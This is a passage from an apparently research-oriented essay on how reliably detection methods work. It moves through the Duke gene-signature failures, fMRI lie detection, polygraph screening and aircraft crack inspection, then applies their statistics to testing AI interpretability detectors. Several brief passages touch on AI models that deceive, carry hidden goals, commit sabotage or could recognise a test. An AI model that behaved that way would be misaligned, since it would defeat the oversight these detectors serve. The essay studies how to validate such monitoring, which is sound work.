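Doctors also use genes to choose cancer treatments. Some tests measure gene expression, which is how active each gene is in a tumour, instead of reading the gene sequence, but they raise the same question about what the results mean. A microarray measures the expression of thousands of genes at once, and a gene-expression signature is a formula that combines some of these measurements into a prediction.

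In 2006 Anil Potti, Joseph Nevins and colleagues at Duke University published signatures that were supposed to predict which chemotherapy drug would work for a patient. Other scientists had tested every common drug on a standard collection of cancer cells grown in the laboratory. For each drug, the Duke group picked the most sensitive and most resistant cells, found the genes whose activity differed most between them, and used those genes to classify patients' tumours. They reported good results on patients' samples.

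Doctors at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas wanted to use the method and asked two statisticians, Keith Baggerly and Kevin Coombes, to look into it. The published descriptions were too vague to follow, so they had to infer the Duke group's steps from the data. *Deriving chemosensitivity from cell lines* (Baggerly and Coombes, 2009) reports a series of very simple mistakes.

The Duke group had tested its signature for the drug doxorubicin on 122 samples, listing 23 as sensitive and 99 as resistant. In the study that had collected the samples, 94 were listed as sensitive and 28 as resistant. The labels were reversed in the data used to build the signature, so the signature would tend to recommend the drug to the people it was least likely to help. Only 84 of the 122 samples were distinct, and one appeared four times, labelled sensitive once and resistant three times.

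For cisplatin, someone had shifted the list of genes by one row, so almost every gene on it was the neighbour of the one the software had selected. When Baggerly and Coombes undid the shift, 41 of the 45 entries matched the software's selection. The other four were for DNA-repair genes, which the Duke group had singled out as a biological reason to believe the signature. The software had not selected any of them, and two of the four entries were for measurements that the microarray did not make.

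Baggerly and Coombes also checked a trial in which the signatures had supposedly predicted how breast-cancer patients would respond to combinations of drugs. A common measure of such predictions is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient who responds gets a higher score than one who does not. A perfect test has an AUC of 1, and a coin toss has an AUC of 0.5. For the best-performing drug, the reported predictions had an AUC of 0.943. When Baggerly and Coombes tried to recreate them, they got 0.348, which is worse than chance.

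By then doctors were using the signatures to help choose patients' treatments. The Institute of Medicine's *Evolution of Translational Omics* (2012), a report from a US advisory body, covers three Duke trials, two in lung cancer and one in breast cancer, which had enrolled 127 patients by July 2010. Baggerly and Coombes had started questioning the Duke group in November 2006, about seven months before the first of these trials enrolled anyone. Duke suspended the trials in October 2009 and ordered an external review. It restarted them in February 2010, suspended them again that July and eventually ended them. The original paper was retracted in January 2011.

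People at several institutions could have spotted the errors, so a lack of statistical knowledge probably doesn't explain this. The reviewers at Duke's cancer centre apparently took publication in good journals as evidence that the science was sound. In a March 2008 grant application, Potti called it "probably a little bit premature" to use the signature for the drug pemetrexed to sort patients, although a Duke trial had been doing so since the previous October. Duke later contacted 162 co-authors of Potti's papers, none of whom had previously raised concerns. The National Cancer Institute, however, obtained the data and computer code for another of the group's tests and found that its model was unstable.

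The Institute of Medicine also criticised the Duke group for testing signatures that were not yet "locked down". Locking a test means fixing its formula and cut-offs before anyone tries it on new patients. Otherwise the developers can keep adjusting it until the results look good, and the held-back data no longer provides an independent test. Crystallographers would have the same problem if they adjusted a model to fit the data they had held back to calculate R-free.

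### Two tests that lasted

Oncotype DX is a test for women with early, hormone-sensitive breast cancer. Most of these women stay well on hormone-blocking drugs alone, but doctors used to recommend chemotherapy for most of them because they could not tell who needed it. The test measures 21 genes and gives a score from 0 to 100 for the risk that the cancer will return elsewhere in the body.

Genomic Health, which developed the test, chose the genes using tumours from 447 patients. It fixed its methods in a protocol signed in August 2003 and then measured 668 stored tumours from patients in an older trial. A separate research group held the records of the patients' outcomes, and the company could not see those records until it had handed over its measurements. Recurrence was far less common among women with low scores than among those with high scores. A smaller study of 149 patients at MD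 Anderson found no such link. The Institute of Medicine mentions how those patients were selected as a possible reason.

This showed that the score could predict recurrence, but not that women with middling scores could safely skip chemotherapy. To find out, the National Cancer Institute began a large trial called TAILORx in 2006. It enrolled 10,273 women, and the main analysis included 6,711 with scores from 11 to 25. Researchers randomly assigned these women to hormone therapy, either alone or with chemotherapy.

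The answer took twelve years. Sparano, Gray and colleagues (2018), in *Adjuvant Chemotherapy Guided by a 21-Gene Expression Assay in Breast Cancer*, estimate that after nine years 83.3% of the women assigned hormone therapy alone were alive without a recurrence or a new cancer, compared with 84.3% of those also assigned chemotherapy. Nearly a fifth of the women assigned chemotherapy did not have it, which could have hidden a benefit, but the difference was still small when the women were grouped by the treatment they actually received (83.1% and 84.7%). The main exception was women aged 50 or younger with scores from 16 to 25, who seemed to get some benefit from chemotherapy.

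Doctors were using Oncotype DX well before this result. US cancer specialists included it in their guidelines in 2007, and by the time of the Institute of Medicine report, doctors had ordered it for more than 175,000 patients. That was probably reasonable, given the blinded test on stored tumours. But for more than a decade they had no direct evidence about how to treat women with middling scores, who turned out to be the majority of those in the trial.

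A rival test, MammaPrint, shows how easily careful researchers can overrate a signature. A Dutch group developed it in 2002 from the tumours of 78 patients. In a follow-up study of 295 patients, those whose signature indicated a poor outlook developed distant tumours at about five times the rate of the others. But the group had already used the tumours of 61 of these patients to develop the signature. In a later study of 307 new patients, the ratio was 2.3. The test was still useful, and the FDA cleared it in 2007. A large randomised trial was still under way in 2012.

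### Collins's patient in 2010

In the 1999 lecture, Collins described an imaginary visit to the doctor in 2010. John, aged 23, smokes and has high cholesterol, and his father died young after heart trouble. He has 15 genetic tests and learns that he has below-average risks of prostate cancer and Alzheimer's disease but four times the usual risk of colon cancer and six times the usual risk of lung cancer. His doctor prescribes drugs to suit his genes, and John gives up smoking because of his lung cancer risk.

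The table compares this story, and the lecture's forecast for the genome itself, with what happened.

| Forecast | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Complete human genome sequence by 2003 | The project finished in 2003 | Right |
| John can have genetic tests for many common diseases | Companies sold such tests, but many of the predictions had little medical value | Partly right |
| The tests reveal large differences in his risks | Known variants explained only a small part of the inherited risk of common diseases | Mostly wrong |
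| Drugs chosen to suit his genes bring his heart risk down to normal | Genes predicted the response to more than a dozen drugs, but doctors prescribed statins for cholesterol without genetic tests | Mostly wrong |
| Learning his genetic risk leads him to stop smoking | Later trials found no such effect | Probably wrong |
| Family doctors practise genetic medicine routinely | The genome project had not directly affected most people's care | Wrong |

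*The impact of communicating genetic risks of disease on risk-reducing health behaviour* (2016) combines 18 studies of people who learned their genetic risks. The six that covered smoking, with 2,663 participants, together showed no significant effect on it. The studies were mostly of low quality, so a modest effect is still possible.

Collins was more generous in 2010, and judged that all six predictions on a slide from around 2000 had come true, with some caveats. But those predictions were much easier to satisfy. One was that predictive tests would be "available" for a dozen conditions, without specifying how well they would work. Collins called the consequences for clinical medicine so far "modest". There were some real successes by then, including several cancer drugs aimed at particular genetic changes. Collins also thought that people generally overestimate what a new technology will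 do in the short term and underestimate what it will do later.

The lecture was right about sequencing and badly wrong about what doctors would be able to do with the results. The error was foreseeable. In a reply to the lecture, the Office of Genomics and Disease Prevention, part of the US public health agency, called the story optimistic and pointed out that there was little investment in the studies needed to make it come true. Working out how each variant affects people's health meant following large numbers of people for years, without the budget, deadline or clear endpoint that the genome project had.

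### Dates for reading and for meaning

The first demonstration of sequencing clearly dates to 1977, but the date of routine use depends on whether testing a single gene counts. Clinicians were already using tests for single disease mutations in the 1990s, long before the FDA cleared a high-throughput machine. The breast-cancer signatures are the best case for interpreting what genes mean, because they have passed all three milestones.

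| Milestone | Reading DNA | Predicting breast-cancer recurrence from gene activity |
|---|---|---|
| First demonstration | 1977, Sanger's method | 2002, the signature behind MammaPrint |
| Error measured | 2013–15, Genome in a Bottle | 2004, blinded test of Oncotype DX (or 2018, TAILORx, for the treatment decision) |
| Routine use in consequential decisions | 2013, first clearance of a high-throughput sequencer (or the 1990s, tests for single genes) | 2007, US treatment guidelines |
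| Lag from first to last | 36 years (or about 20) | 5 years |

The five-year lag is too short to be a reliable guide to interpretability. Genomic Health could measure its error quickly because hospitals had kept tumours from hundreds of women whose later health was on record. Interpretability researchers have no comparable archive of models with known natural faults, so they have to rely on faults planted deliberately. The lag also comes from signatures that were selected because they succeeded, whereas the Duke tests, which reached patients at about the same time, never became dependable. For depression, the third milestone has no date because doctors still do not routinely use DNA to predict who will become depressed.

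## Functional brain imaging and the attempt to detect lies with it

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) lets researchers observe activity in a living brain without surgery. Since 1992 they have used it to find which parts of the brain become more active when people read, move or make decisions. Of the older methods, it is probably the closest to interpretability. In both fields, researchers take a huge number of measurements inside a network that nobody designed by hand and search them for patterns that go with a particular mental state or behaviour. Some researchers have tried to use fMRI to tell whether a person is lying.

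### From blood to a coloured map

An MRI scanner uses a strong magnet and radio waves to make pictures of soft tissue. Ordinary, structural MRI shows anatomy, while functional MRI measures brain activity indirectly, through changes in blood oxygen. When neurons in one area work harder, fresh blood flows in and brings more oxygen than they use. Blood that carries oxygen has different magnetic properties from blood that has given it up, so the signal rises slightly, usually by a few per cent at most. The rise peaks about five seconds after the activity that caused it, whereas neurons fire within thousandths of a second.

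The scanner divides the brain into small blocks called voxels. Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009), in *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, give a typical figure of 40,000 to 500,000 voxels per image, with a new image every two or three seconds. A single voxel can contain hundreds of thousands of neurons. To map the areas involved in reading, for example, researchers do roughly the following:

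1. Scan volunteers while they alternate between reading words and looking at meaningless patterns.
2. Correct the images for head movement, blur them slightly to reduce noise, and stretch each brain to fit a standard one.
3. Test, for each voxel, whether the signal was higher during reading, allowing for the delay in blood flow.
4. Combine the volunteers' results and colour in the voxels where the difference passes a threshold.

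The bright patches in the final picture therefore show the results of statistical tests. An area with no colour may have been active during both tasks, or may have just missed the threshold.

### Scans of anatomy reached hospitals faster

In October 1971 doctors in London scanned their first patient with computed tomography (CT), which builds a cross-section of the body from many X-ray measurements. American hospitals were installing the machines by 1973. Structural MRI took longer. Paul Lauterbur published the first image, of two small tubes of water, in 1973, and the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first MRI scanners in 1984.

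Much of that eleven-year lag went into engineering, such as building magnets large enough for a person. Doctors could check directly what the pictures meant, so they did not need a long argument about it. If a scan showed a tumour, a surgeon could open the skull and look for it, and if a patient died, a pathologist could compare the scan with the brain. fMRI has no such simple check, because opening the skull would not reveal a mental act such as trying to remember a phone number.

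### The salmon and the software

With 130,000 voxels and a significance threshold of 0.001, noise alone should produce about 130 "active" voxels. To show what this could lead to, Bennett, Baird and colleagues put a dead salmon in a scanner in a study they first presented in 2009, *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon*. They showed it 48 photographs of people in social situations and asked it what the people were feeling. At the 0.001 threshold, they found a cluster of active voxels in the salmon's brain cavity and another in its spinal column. Both disappeared when they corrected for the number of tests, as geneticists do in genome-wide studies. (AI researchers later borrowed the fish for *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025).)

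All the major software packages already offered suitable corrections, but Bennett and colleagues checked 490 studies from 2008 in five journals and found that 143 had not used one. At a conference poster session, 33 of 42 researchers had not used one.

Some of the corrections were also faulty. In a popular one, the researcher keeps every voxel that passes a first, fairly lenient threshold, then checks whether any remaining cluster of neighbouring voxels is larger than chance would produce. The software's estimate of how large chance clusters get depends on an assumption about how similar nearby voxels are.

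Anders Eklund, Thomas Nichols and Hans Knutsson tested that assumption in *Cluster failure* (2016). They took scans of healthy people resting in the scanner, invented timings for a task that never took place, and ran 3 million group analyses with three common packages. Any activity linked to the imaginary task was a false positive. A sound method would have produced false positives in 5% of the analyses. With a first threshold of 0.01, the usual methods produced them in 50% or more. A stricter first threshold of 0.001 brought the rate much closer to 5%, but it usually remained higher. The main cause was that distant voxels resembled each other more than the software assumed, so chance produced larger clusters than expected.

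The paper originally said that its results called some 40,000 studies into question. *False-Positive fMRI Hits The Mainstream* (Neuroskeptic, 2016) collected some of the headlines that followed, including one about a software bug that could "invalidate 15 years of brain research". Nichols regretted the number, and in *Errata for Cluster failure* (NISOx blog, 2016) he estimated that about 3,500 studies had used the worst setting. The journal published a correction. He also estimated that 13,000 studies had not adjusted for multiple tests at all, which seems worse. The error rate was also easy to misread. A rate of 50% means that half of all analyses of pure noise would find something, not that half of all published findings are false.

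The developers of AFNI, one of the three packages, argued in *FMRI Clustering and False Positive Rates* (2017) that the paper had focused on the highest error rates and was "unnecessarily alarmist". Guillaume Flandin and Karl Friston, who work on another of the packages, replied in *Analysis of family‐wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping* that the method fails only with a lenient first threshold, and that this was already well known. In *Cluster failure revisited*, Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols (2018) then tried more realistic imaginary tasks and found much the same error rates. They estimated that about 2,500 of 23,000 studies had used the worst setting.

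Most of the literature did not depend on the worst setting, as the critics said. But researchers had relied on these methods for about two decades before anyone tested them this thoroughly on real scans where the right answer was known.

### Seventy teams and one set of scans

Even without a faulty correction, researchers must make many choices about how to clean and analyse the data. In *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams* (2020), Rotem Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues gave 70 teams the same scans of 108 people making decisions about gambles. Each team had up to 100 days to test nine hypotheses using its usual methods and answer yes or no to each. One hypothesis, for example, was that a certain area became more active as the possible winnings increased.

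No two teams used the same procedure. They largely agreed on four hypotheses, with 84% reporting a significant result for one and only 6% for each of the other three. For the remaining five, between 21% and 37% reported one. On average, a fifth of the teams disagreed with the majority, where the maximum possible is half. For every hypothesis, at least four teams reported a significant result, so a researcher who wanted one could have found a respectable analysis that produced it.

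The teams agreed more than their answers suggest. Many had similar maps before they applied a threshold, and pooling the maps gave a fairly consistent picture. *The Failure of Blobology*, a commentary on the experiment, points out that forcing a yes-or-no answer adds to the disagreement. But some of the differences were mistakes. For two of the hypotheses, seven teams had maps that showed the opposite pattern to most of the others, and four of those teams had failed to separate the effect of larger winnings from the effect of doing the task at all.

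Researchers also overestimated the share of teams that would report a significant finding. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues paid them to bet on it. Averaged over the nine hypotheses, people from the teams predicted 60% and outsiders predicted 69%, but the true figure was about 28%. Germani, Fromont and colleagues (2025), in *HCP Multi-Pipeline*, still describe the root causes of such variation as an open question.

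### Why one person's scan is hard to interpret

A diagnosis or a verdict is about one person, but fMRI is much better at describing the average of a group. By the 2000s, however, researchers were reporting that brain activity tracked people's personalities almost perfectly. In one study, researchers scanned 13 people while others left them out of a game, and found a correlation of 0.88 between activity in one brain area and how upset the participants said they were. Another study reported a correlation of 0.96 between brain activity and proneness to anxiety.

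Vul and colleagues thought these figures were too high to be plausible. Two noisy measurements cannot be expected to agree better than the noise allows:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

Reliability here means how closely repeated measurements agree. Vul and colleagues estimated it at about 0.8 for personality questionnaires and 0.7 for fMRI, so even if a personality trait and brain activity were perfectly correlated, the measured correlation would be only about 0.75.

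Vul and colleagues asked the researchers behind 55 papers how they had calculated their correlations. Of the 53 who replied, 28 had first picked the voxels that correlated best with the trait, then reported the correlation for those voxels using the same data. To illustrate the problem, Vul's team used the same method to find a correlation of −0.87 between the temperature on an Alaskan island and a group of share prices. They checked 3,315 shares over ten days and kept the ones that fitted. The remedy is to use one part of the data to choose the voxels and another to measure the correlation, much as crystallographers hold back reflections to calculate R-free.

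In their *Commentary on Vul et al.'s (2009) "Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies"*, Nichols and Poline (2009) called that paper's argument overstated and objected to the demand that researchers retract or restate their results. In *Big Correlations in Little Studies*, Yarkoni (2009) agreed that the correlations were grossly inflated but mainly blamed small samples combined with strict thresholds, which also exaggerate effects in genetics.

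Later evidence suggests that small samples were at least a large part of the problem. In *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals*, Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues (2022) used scans of about 50,000 people. The largest correlation between a single brain measurement and a psychological trait that held up in new data was 0.16, which accounts for less than 3% of the differences between people. A typical study had about 25 participants, few enough for chance alone to shift a correlation by about 0.5 in either direction. Spisak, Bingel and Wager (2023) replied in *Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes* that methods that combine signals from across the brain can need far fewer people. Betty Tijms, quoted in Alzforum's *Like GWAS, BWAS Need Thousands of Participants*, thought effects might also be larger in Alzheimer's disease than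 in healthy people.

Adding participants does not make a measurement suitable for judging an individual if that person's result changes each time it is repeated. *What Is the Test-Retest Reliability of Common Task-Functional MRI Measures?* (Elliott, Knodt and colleagues, 2020) pooled 90 experiments and found an average reliability of 0.397, well below the 0.7 that Vul and colleagues had assumed. A common recommendation is at least 0.8 for clinical use and 0.9 for interpreting one person's score. In two newer sets of scans, reliability for 11 common tasks ranged from 0.067 to 0.485. Structural measurements of the same people, such as the total surface area of the cortex, mostly had reliabilities above 0.9.

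All 11 tasks reliably activated the expected area in the group average. Elliott and colleagues explain that researchers had designed such tasks to produce the same response in everyone, which is ideal for finding out what an area does but leaves little real variation for telling people apart. They don't think the scanner is the cause, and they suggest longer scans and tasks designed to bring out individual differences.

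### Mapping before brain surgery

fMRI does work for individual patients in at least one important case. Before removing a tumour or the source of epileptic seizures, surgeons want to know where the patient's brain controls movement and speech. The effects are large, the question is narrow, and there are independent ways to check the answer. A surgeon can stimulate the exposed brain of an awake patient with an electrode and see whether speech stops. In the Wada test, a doctor briefly anaesthetises one half of the brain to see whether the patient can still talk.

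In 1996 Jeffrey Binder and colleagues compared fMRI with the Wada test in 22 epilepsy patients, and the two methods agreed on which side was dominant for language in every case. In a 2013 comparison of 229 patients, the two methods disagreed in 14%. The Wada test is sometimes wrong too, so fMRI may have been right for some of those patients. American doctors gained standard billing codes for fMRI in 2007, and in 2017 the American Academy of Neurology accepted it as an alternative to the Wada test for some epilepsy patients.

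### From activity back to thoughts

A surgeon's map shows which brain areas respond during a known task, such as naming pictures. Lie detection requires the opposite inference, from the response to what the person is doing. Psychologists call this reverse inference, and it is often weak because most brain areas take part in many activities.

Russell Poldrack showed how weak in 2006, using a database of published brain-imaging experiments. Broca's area is famous for its role in language. It was active in 166 of 869 comparisons that involved language (19%) and in 199 of 2,353 that did not (8.5%). Suppose someone starts out thinking it equally likely that a person is using language or not, and then sees activity in Broca's area. The new probability is

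0.5 × 0.19 / (0.5 × 0.19 + 0.5 × 0.085) ≈ 0.69

So activity in the best-known language area raises the probability only from 50% to 69%. Lying is probably harder to identify, because the areas that are more active when people lie also tend to be active when they concentrate, hold back a habitual response or try to remember something. An honest but nervous defendant might do all of these. Probes for deception in AI models have the same weakness.

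### Lie detection in the laboratory and in court

Sean Spence and colleagues published the first fMRI study of lying in 2001, and by 2005 researchers were trying to detect lies in individuals. Andrew Kozel and colleagues asked people to take either a ring or a watch from a drawer and then deny having taken either. They built their method on 30 people and tested it on 31 others. It correctly identified the object taken by 28 of the 31 (90%).

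This study properly tested the method on new people, but all of them were lying about something, so it could not show how often the method would flag an innocent person. In 2009 Kozel's group had some participants, but not others, carry out a pretend act of sabotage, and all of them denied it. The method identified all nine of the saboteurs it assessed, but it also wrongly flagged 10 of the 15 innocent people. These numbers are small, but that false-alarm rate is terrible for a lie detector.

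People can also learn to beat the test. In 2011, Giorgio Ganis and colleagues reported that they could detect with 100% accuracy when volunteers were concealing their date of birth. When they taught the volunteers to make unnoticeable finger or toe movements in response to certain other dates, accuracy fell to 33%.

Two American companies, No Lie MRI and Cephos, were selling the technique well before most of these problems were understood. Cephos's chief executive, Steven Laken, scanned Lorne Semrau, a psychologist accused of defrauding public health insurers in Tennessee. Semrau's lawyers wanted to use the scans as evidence that he had not meant to commit fraud. The scans covered two topics, and the first scan on one of them indicated that he was lying. Laken attributed this to tiredness and repeated the scan later, and Semrau passed.

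Magistrate Judge Tu Pham recommended excluding the evidence in 2010. Researchers had tested the method and published the results in peer-reviewed journals, but nobody knew its error rate outside the laboratory, and scientists did not generally accept it for real cases. The volunteers in the studies were younger than Semrau and risked little by lying on an experimenter's instructions, whereas he faced prison. Laken could not say whether Semrau had answered any particular question truthfully, only that he had been truthful overall. The trial court excluded the scans, and a jury convicted Semrau of three counts of fraud. An appeals court upheld the exclusion in *United States v. Semrau* in 2012.

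Pham did suggest that courts might one day admit such scans even without a measured error rate for real cases, if the method improved and scientists came to accept it.

### The polygraph became routine anyway

The polygraph, the traditional lie detector, records breathing, sweating, heart rate and blood pressure while someone answers questions. It also relies on reverse inference, because fear and indignation can produce the same signs as lying. *The Polygraph and Lie Detection*, a 2003 review by the US National Research Council, found a median AUC of about 0.86 in laboratory studies of specific incidents, meaning a liar would get a more suspicious score than a truthful person about 86% of the time. The council considered this well above chance but well below perfection, and most of the studies were poor.

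The council then worked out what would happen if an agency tested 10,000 employees, ten of whom were spies. It assumed an AUC of 0.90, which was generous for this kind of screening:

| Where the agency sets the pass mark | Spies who fail | Spies who pass | Innocent people who fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| To catch most spies | 8 | 2 | 1,598 |
| To accuse few innocent people | 2 | 8 | 39 |

With the first setting, about 200 people fail the polygraph for every spy caught. With the second, most of the spies pass, keep their jobs and have the pass on their record. Developers would face the same trade-off if they used a probe to look for rare acts of sabotage among millions of harmless conversations.

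American security agencies had been using the polygraph for half a century by then, and they kept using it. It may deter some spies, and people sometimes confess because they believe it works, so an agency can find it useful even if its readings are poor. Routine use of a method is therefore weak evidence that it is accurate.

### Dates for each use

The 2007 date for routine surgical use marks when hospitals had an ordinary way to bill for it, though many had already been doing it for years. The dates for CT and structural MRI likewise mark when hospitals could start to rely on them. The polygraph's milestones are out of order because agencies adopted it long before anyone had a decent estimate of its errors.

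| Use | First demonstration | Error measured | Routine use in consequential decisions | Lag from first to last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CT | 1971, first patient | 1970s, against surgery and autopsy | 1973, first US hospitals | 2 years |
| Structural MRI | 1973, first image | 1980s, against surgery and autopsy | 1984, US approval | 11 years |
| fMRI before brain surgery | 1992, first human studies | 1996, against the Wada test | 2007, US billing codes | 15 years |
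| fMRI lie detection | 2001, first study of lying | 2005, in the laboratory only | None | At least 25 years |
| Polygraph | 1921, first police use | 2003, review of mostly laboratory studies | By the 1950s, security screening | About 30 years |

Lie detection by fMRI should stay in the reference class even though it has no final date.

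## Crack inspection in aircraft and the measurement of missed faults

Engineers inspect aircraft for cracks with X-rays, ultrasound, magnetic particles and dyes that glow under ultraviolet light, and use the results to help decide whether a part can keep flying. All of these methods miss some cracks, so engineers measure how often that happens and try to design aircraft that can survive undetected cracks. Crack inspection is therefore a good example of a detection method with a known miss rate.

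### Why the Air Force started assuming cracks

Metal that easily bears a load once can crack from fatigue if the load is repeated thousands of times. Most aircraft designers ignored fatigue until the late 1940s. Few early aircraft flew long enough for it to matter (Lincoln, 2000, *Effect of Aircraft Failures on USAF Structural Requirements*). In January and April 1954, two Comets, the first jet airliners, broke up in flight. Regulators responded by requiring large airliners to be "fail-safe", meaning that if one part broke, the rest could carry the load.

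After losing several B-47 bombers to fatigue in the spring of 1958, the US Air Force changed its rule for how long an aircraft could fly. The manufacturer put an aircraft through simulated flights in a laboratory, and the Air Force set the limit by dividing the hours it survived by a safety factor, usually four. The wing structure of the F-111, a fighter-bomber, lasted 16,000 simulated hours. But on 22 December 1969, an F-111 with only about 100 flight hours lost a wing over Nevada, and both crew members died.

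The steel fitting that held the wing had been cracked since it left the factory. The laboratory test could not reveal the crack because it was done on a different aircraft. The manufacturer had also inspected the parts by three methods, all of which missed the crack. According to Lincoln, the magnetic field was too weak to draw iron particles to the crack, the ultrasound could not detect a crack at that angle, and the X-rays probably failed because the crack was so tightly closed.

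To get the F-111s back into service, the Air Force loaded the wings of each aircraft close to their design limit at −40 °C. Steel is more brittle when it is cold, so a smaller crack will break it. A wing that survived could not contain a crack above a certain size, and engineers could calculate how long a smaller one would take to become dangerous. Eleven aircraft failed the test over the next 25 years. Such assurance that a fault is absent is rare, and it was possible here because the physics is well understood and a wing can't recognize a test and change its behavior.

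For new aircraft, the Air Force adopted an approach called damage tolerance, in which designers assume that a crack is already there. AFGROW's *Historical Perspective on Structural Integrity in the USAF*, part of an online design handbook, dates the detailed requirements to July 1974. Berens and Hovey (1981), in *Evaluation of NDE Reliability Characterization*, describe the procedure for each critical part:

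1. Find the length of the longest crack that an inspection could have missed.
2. Predict how fast it will grow in normal use.
3. Calculate when it will be long enough to break the part.
4. Inspect again after half that time.

For example, if inspectors could miss a 5 mm crack that would take 4,000 flight hours to become critical, they inspect again after 2,000 hours to have a second chance of finding it. If they miss 10% of such cracks each time, and the misses are independent, only 1% get past both inspections. But if those 10% lie at an angle the instrument can't detect, the second inspection misses all of them too. Berens and Hovey found that some cracks are much harder to detect than others of the same length.

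Designers have to assume a fairly large crack unless the manufacturer has shown that inspectors can reliably find smaller ones. The default crack size in AFGROW is half an inch (13 mm) for places away from holes after inspection at a maintenance depot, and two inches after a visual check of an assembled aircraft.

### The probability-of-detection curve

An inspector who once found a 1 mm crack may still miss many 10 mm ones, so the smallest crack an inspection method has ever found is a poor measure of its reliability. Rummel and Rathke's *Flaw Detection Reliability Assessment and Analysis* describes how reliability requires shifting the emphasis from the smallest flaw detected to the largest flaw missed. Interpretability papers mostly report the equivalent of the smallest flaw detected.

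The probability of detection is the share of cracks of a given length that representative inspectors would find under given conditions. To measure it, engineers prepare specimens with cracks of many known lengths, mix in some without cracks, and record what the inspectors find. They then fit a curve to the results. Berens and Hovey used

ln[P / (1 − P)] = α + β ln a

where P is the probability of detection, a is the length of the crack, and α and β are numbers chosen to fit the data. In one set of results that they treated as typical, α was −2.9 and β was 1.7, with lengths in millimetres. On that curve, inspectors find half of the cracks that are 5.5 mm long and 90% of those that are 20 mm long. If the curve continues in the same way, they don't reach 99% until the cracks are about 82 mm long. The last few percentage points are the hardest to get.

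The curve also depends on how strong a signal has to be before an inspector reports it. As with the polygraph's pass mark, a lower threshold catches more cracks but also produces more false alarms, and the curve does not show those false alarms.

### Twenty-nine out of twenty-nine

The usual standard is to show, with 95% confidence, that inspectors find at least 90% of cracks of a given size.

Suppose inspectors find ten out of ten. If their true detection rate were only 90%, they would still do this 0.9¹⁰ of the time, or about 35%, so the result is weak evidence. With 28 out of 28, the chance is 5.2%. With 29 out of 29, it is

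0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047

or 4.7%, and lower still if the true rate is below 90%. So 29 detections in 29 trials are just enough. In general, to show a detection rate of p with no misses, the number of trials n has to satisfy

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln p

The inspectors can also allow for one miss, provided that they choose the larger sample before they start.

| Detection rate to demonstrate | Trials with no misses | Chance of passing at exactly that rate | Trials if one miss is allowed |
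|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 4.7% | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 4.8% | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 4.95% | 473 |

Showing a detection rate of 99.9% would take 2,995 trials without a miss. The number of trials needed is roughly three divided by the miss rate.

These costs largely explain why the standard is 90% detection, since a higher figure would have required much larger samples. AFGROW's *NDI Capability Evaluation for Cracks* calls the choice "rather arbitrary" and points out that nobody is really interested in a crack that inspectors find only 90% of the time.

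The resulting crack sizes are also less precise than they appear. Berens and Hovey simulated many experiments in which the true length for 90% detection was 25.4 mm. Half of the experiments gave a 90/95 length above 71 mm, and a tenth gave one above 380 mm. Those errors are on the safe side, but an engineer with one experiment would not know how large the error was. Safety also depends on how many long cracks a fleet has, which the 90/95 length does not measure, so a badly cracked fleet may be unsafe even with good inspectors.

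### What happened outside the laboratory

In the 1970s the Air Force tested how well its inspectors found cracks. In a programme known as "Have Cracks Will Travel", staff from the manufacturer Lockheed took pieces of fatigue-damaged aircraft structure to five maintenance centres and 15 air bases, where inspectors examined them with their normal equipment and methods. The data cover about 22,000 inspections of 174 cracks, with up to 107 people inspecting the same crack. Afterwards, the researchers located and measured the cracks to establish the right answers.

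The results were published in 1978. Even the crack size that inspectors detected half the time was generally up to ten times larger than it should have been, according to Forney (2006) in *Nondestructive Evaluation Technology Initiatives Program II (NTIP II)*, a history of the Air Force's inspection research. The damage-tolerance requirements were already four years old by then, so the Air Force had been relying on inspections before it knew how well they worked in the field. A similar survey of engine parts, completed by 1984, found a smaller shortfall, mainly because engine inspectors worked in more controlled conditions.

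Civil airlines had inspection problems too. On 19 July 1989 a titanium disk in the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 broke apart, and the damage disabled all three hydraulic systems that powered the flight controls. The crew tried to land at Sioux City, Iowa, and 111 of the 296 people on board died. According to the NTSB, the US transport safety agency, the disk had been through six maintenance inspections, the last one 760 flight cycles before the accident. Forney mentions reports that investigators found inspection dye in the crack. If so, the dye had worked, but nobody noticed the crack or recognised it. NTSB's *United Airlines Flight 232 McDonnell Douglas DC-10-10* gives the probable cause as the airline's engine shop not taking enough account of human limitations in inspection.

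An inspector can also dismiss a signal that the instrument has detected. A fan blade broke on United Airlines flight 1175 in 2018. The NTSB (2021) found that heat images from 2010 and 2015 had both shown a signal at the spot where the crack later formed, and that the inspector in 2015 had attributed it to paint. A probability of detection therefore has to account for the people who read the instrument. The same is true of an interpretability tool if a researcher has to decide whether a suspicious feature is harmless.

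Parker, Koshti and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of NASA Standard Nondestructive Evaluation (NDE)*, re-examined 1970s tests linked to the crack sizes that NASA still uses for spacecraft. The original analysis contained mathematical errors and overstated how well inspectors found cracks, and some of the official sizes came from undocumented judgement. NASA had nevertheless used those sizes successfully in many programmes, probably in part because its designs had other safety margins.

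### How many test models would certify a detector?

The same arithmetic applies to AI. To show with 95% confidence that a detector catches at least 90% of planted flaws, researchers would need to test it on 29 independent models, each with a planted flaw, and it would have to catch every one. Showing a detection rate of at least 99% would take 299 models, again with no misses. Researchers would also need to test models without planted flaws, because a detector that always raised the alarm would otherwise pass. If the detector raised no false alarms on 59 of these models, they could conclude with the same confidence that its false-alarm rate is at most 5%.

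The test cases must be independent, which rules out most of the easy ways to reach these numbers. Training 29 copies of one model on the same data to have the same hidden goal is closer to inspecting one crack 29 times. Running thousands of prompts on a single test model has the same problem. The Air Force's 22,000 inspections produced a lot of data on the cracks inspected, but the sample contained only 174 cracks.

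Researchers also have to finalize the detector before the test, as Genomic Health did with its breast-cancer score. A detector with a true detection rate of 90% has a 4.7% chance of catching all 29 flaws. If a team tries 20 such detectors, each on a fresh set of models, the chance that at least one passes is about 62%.

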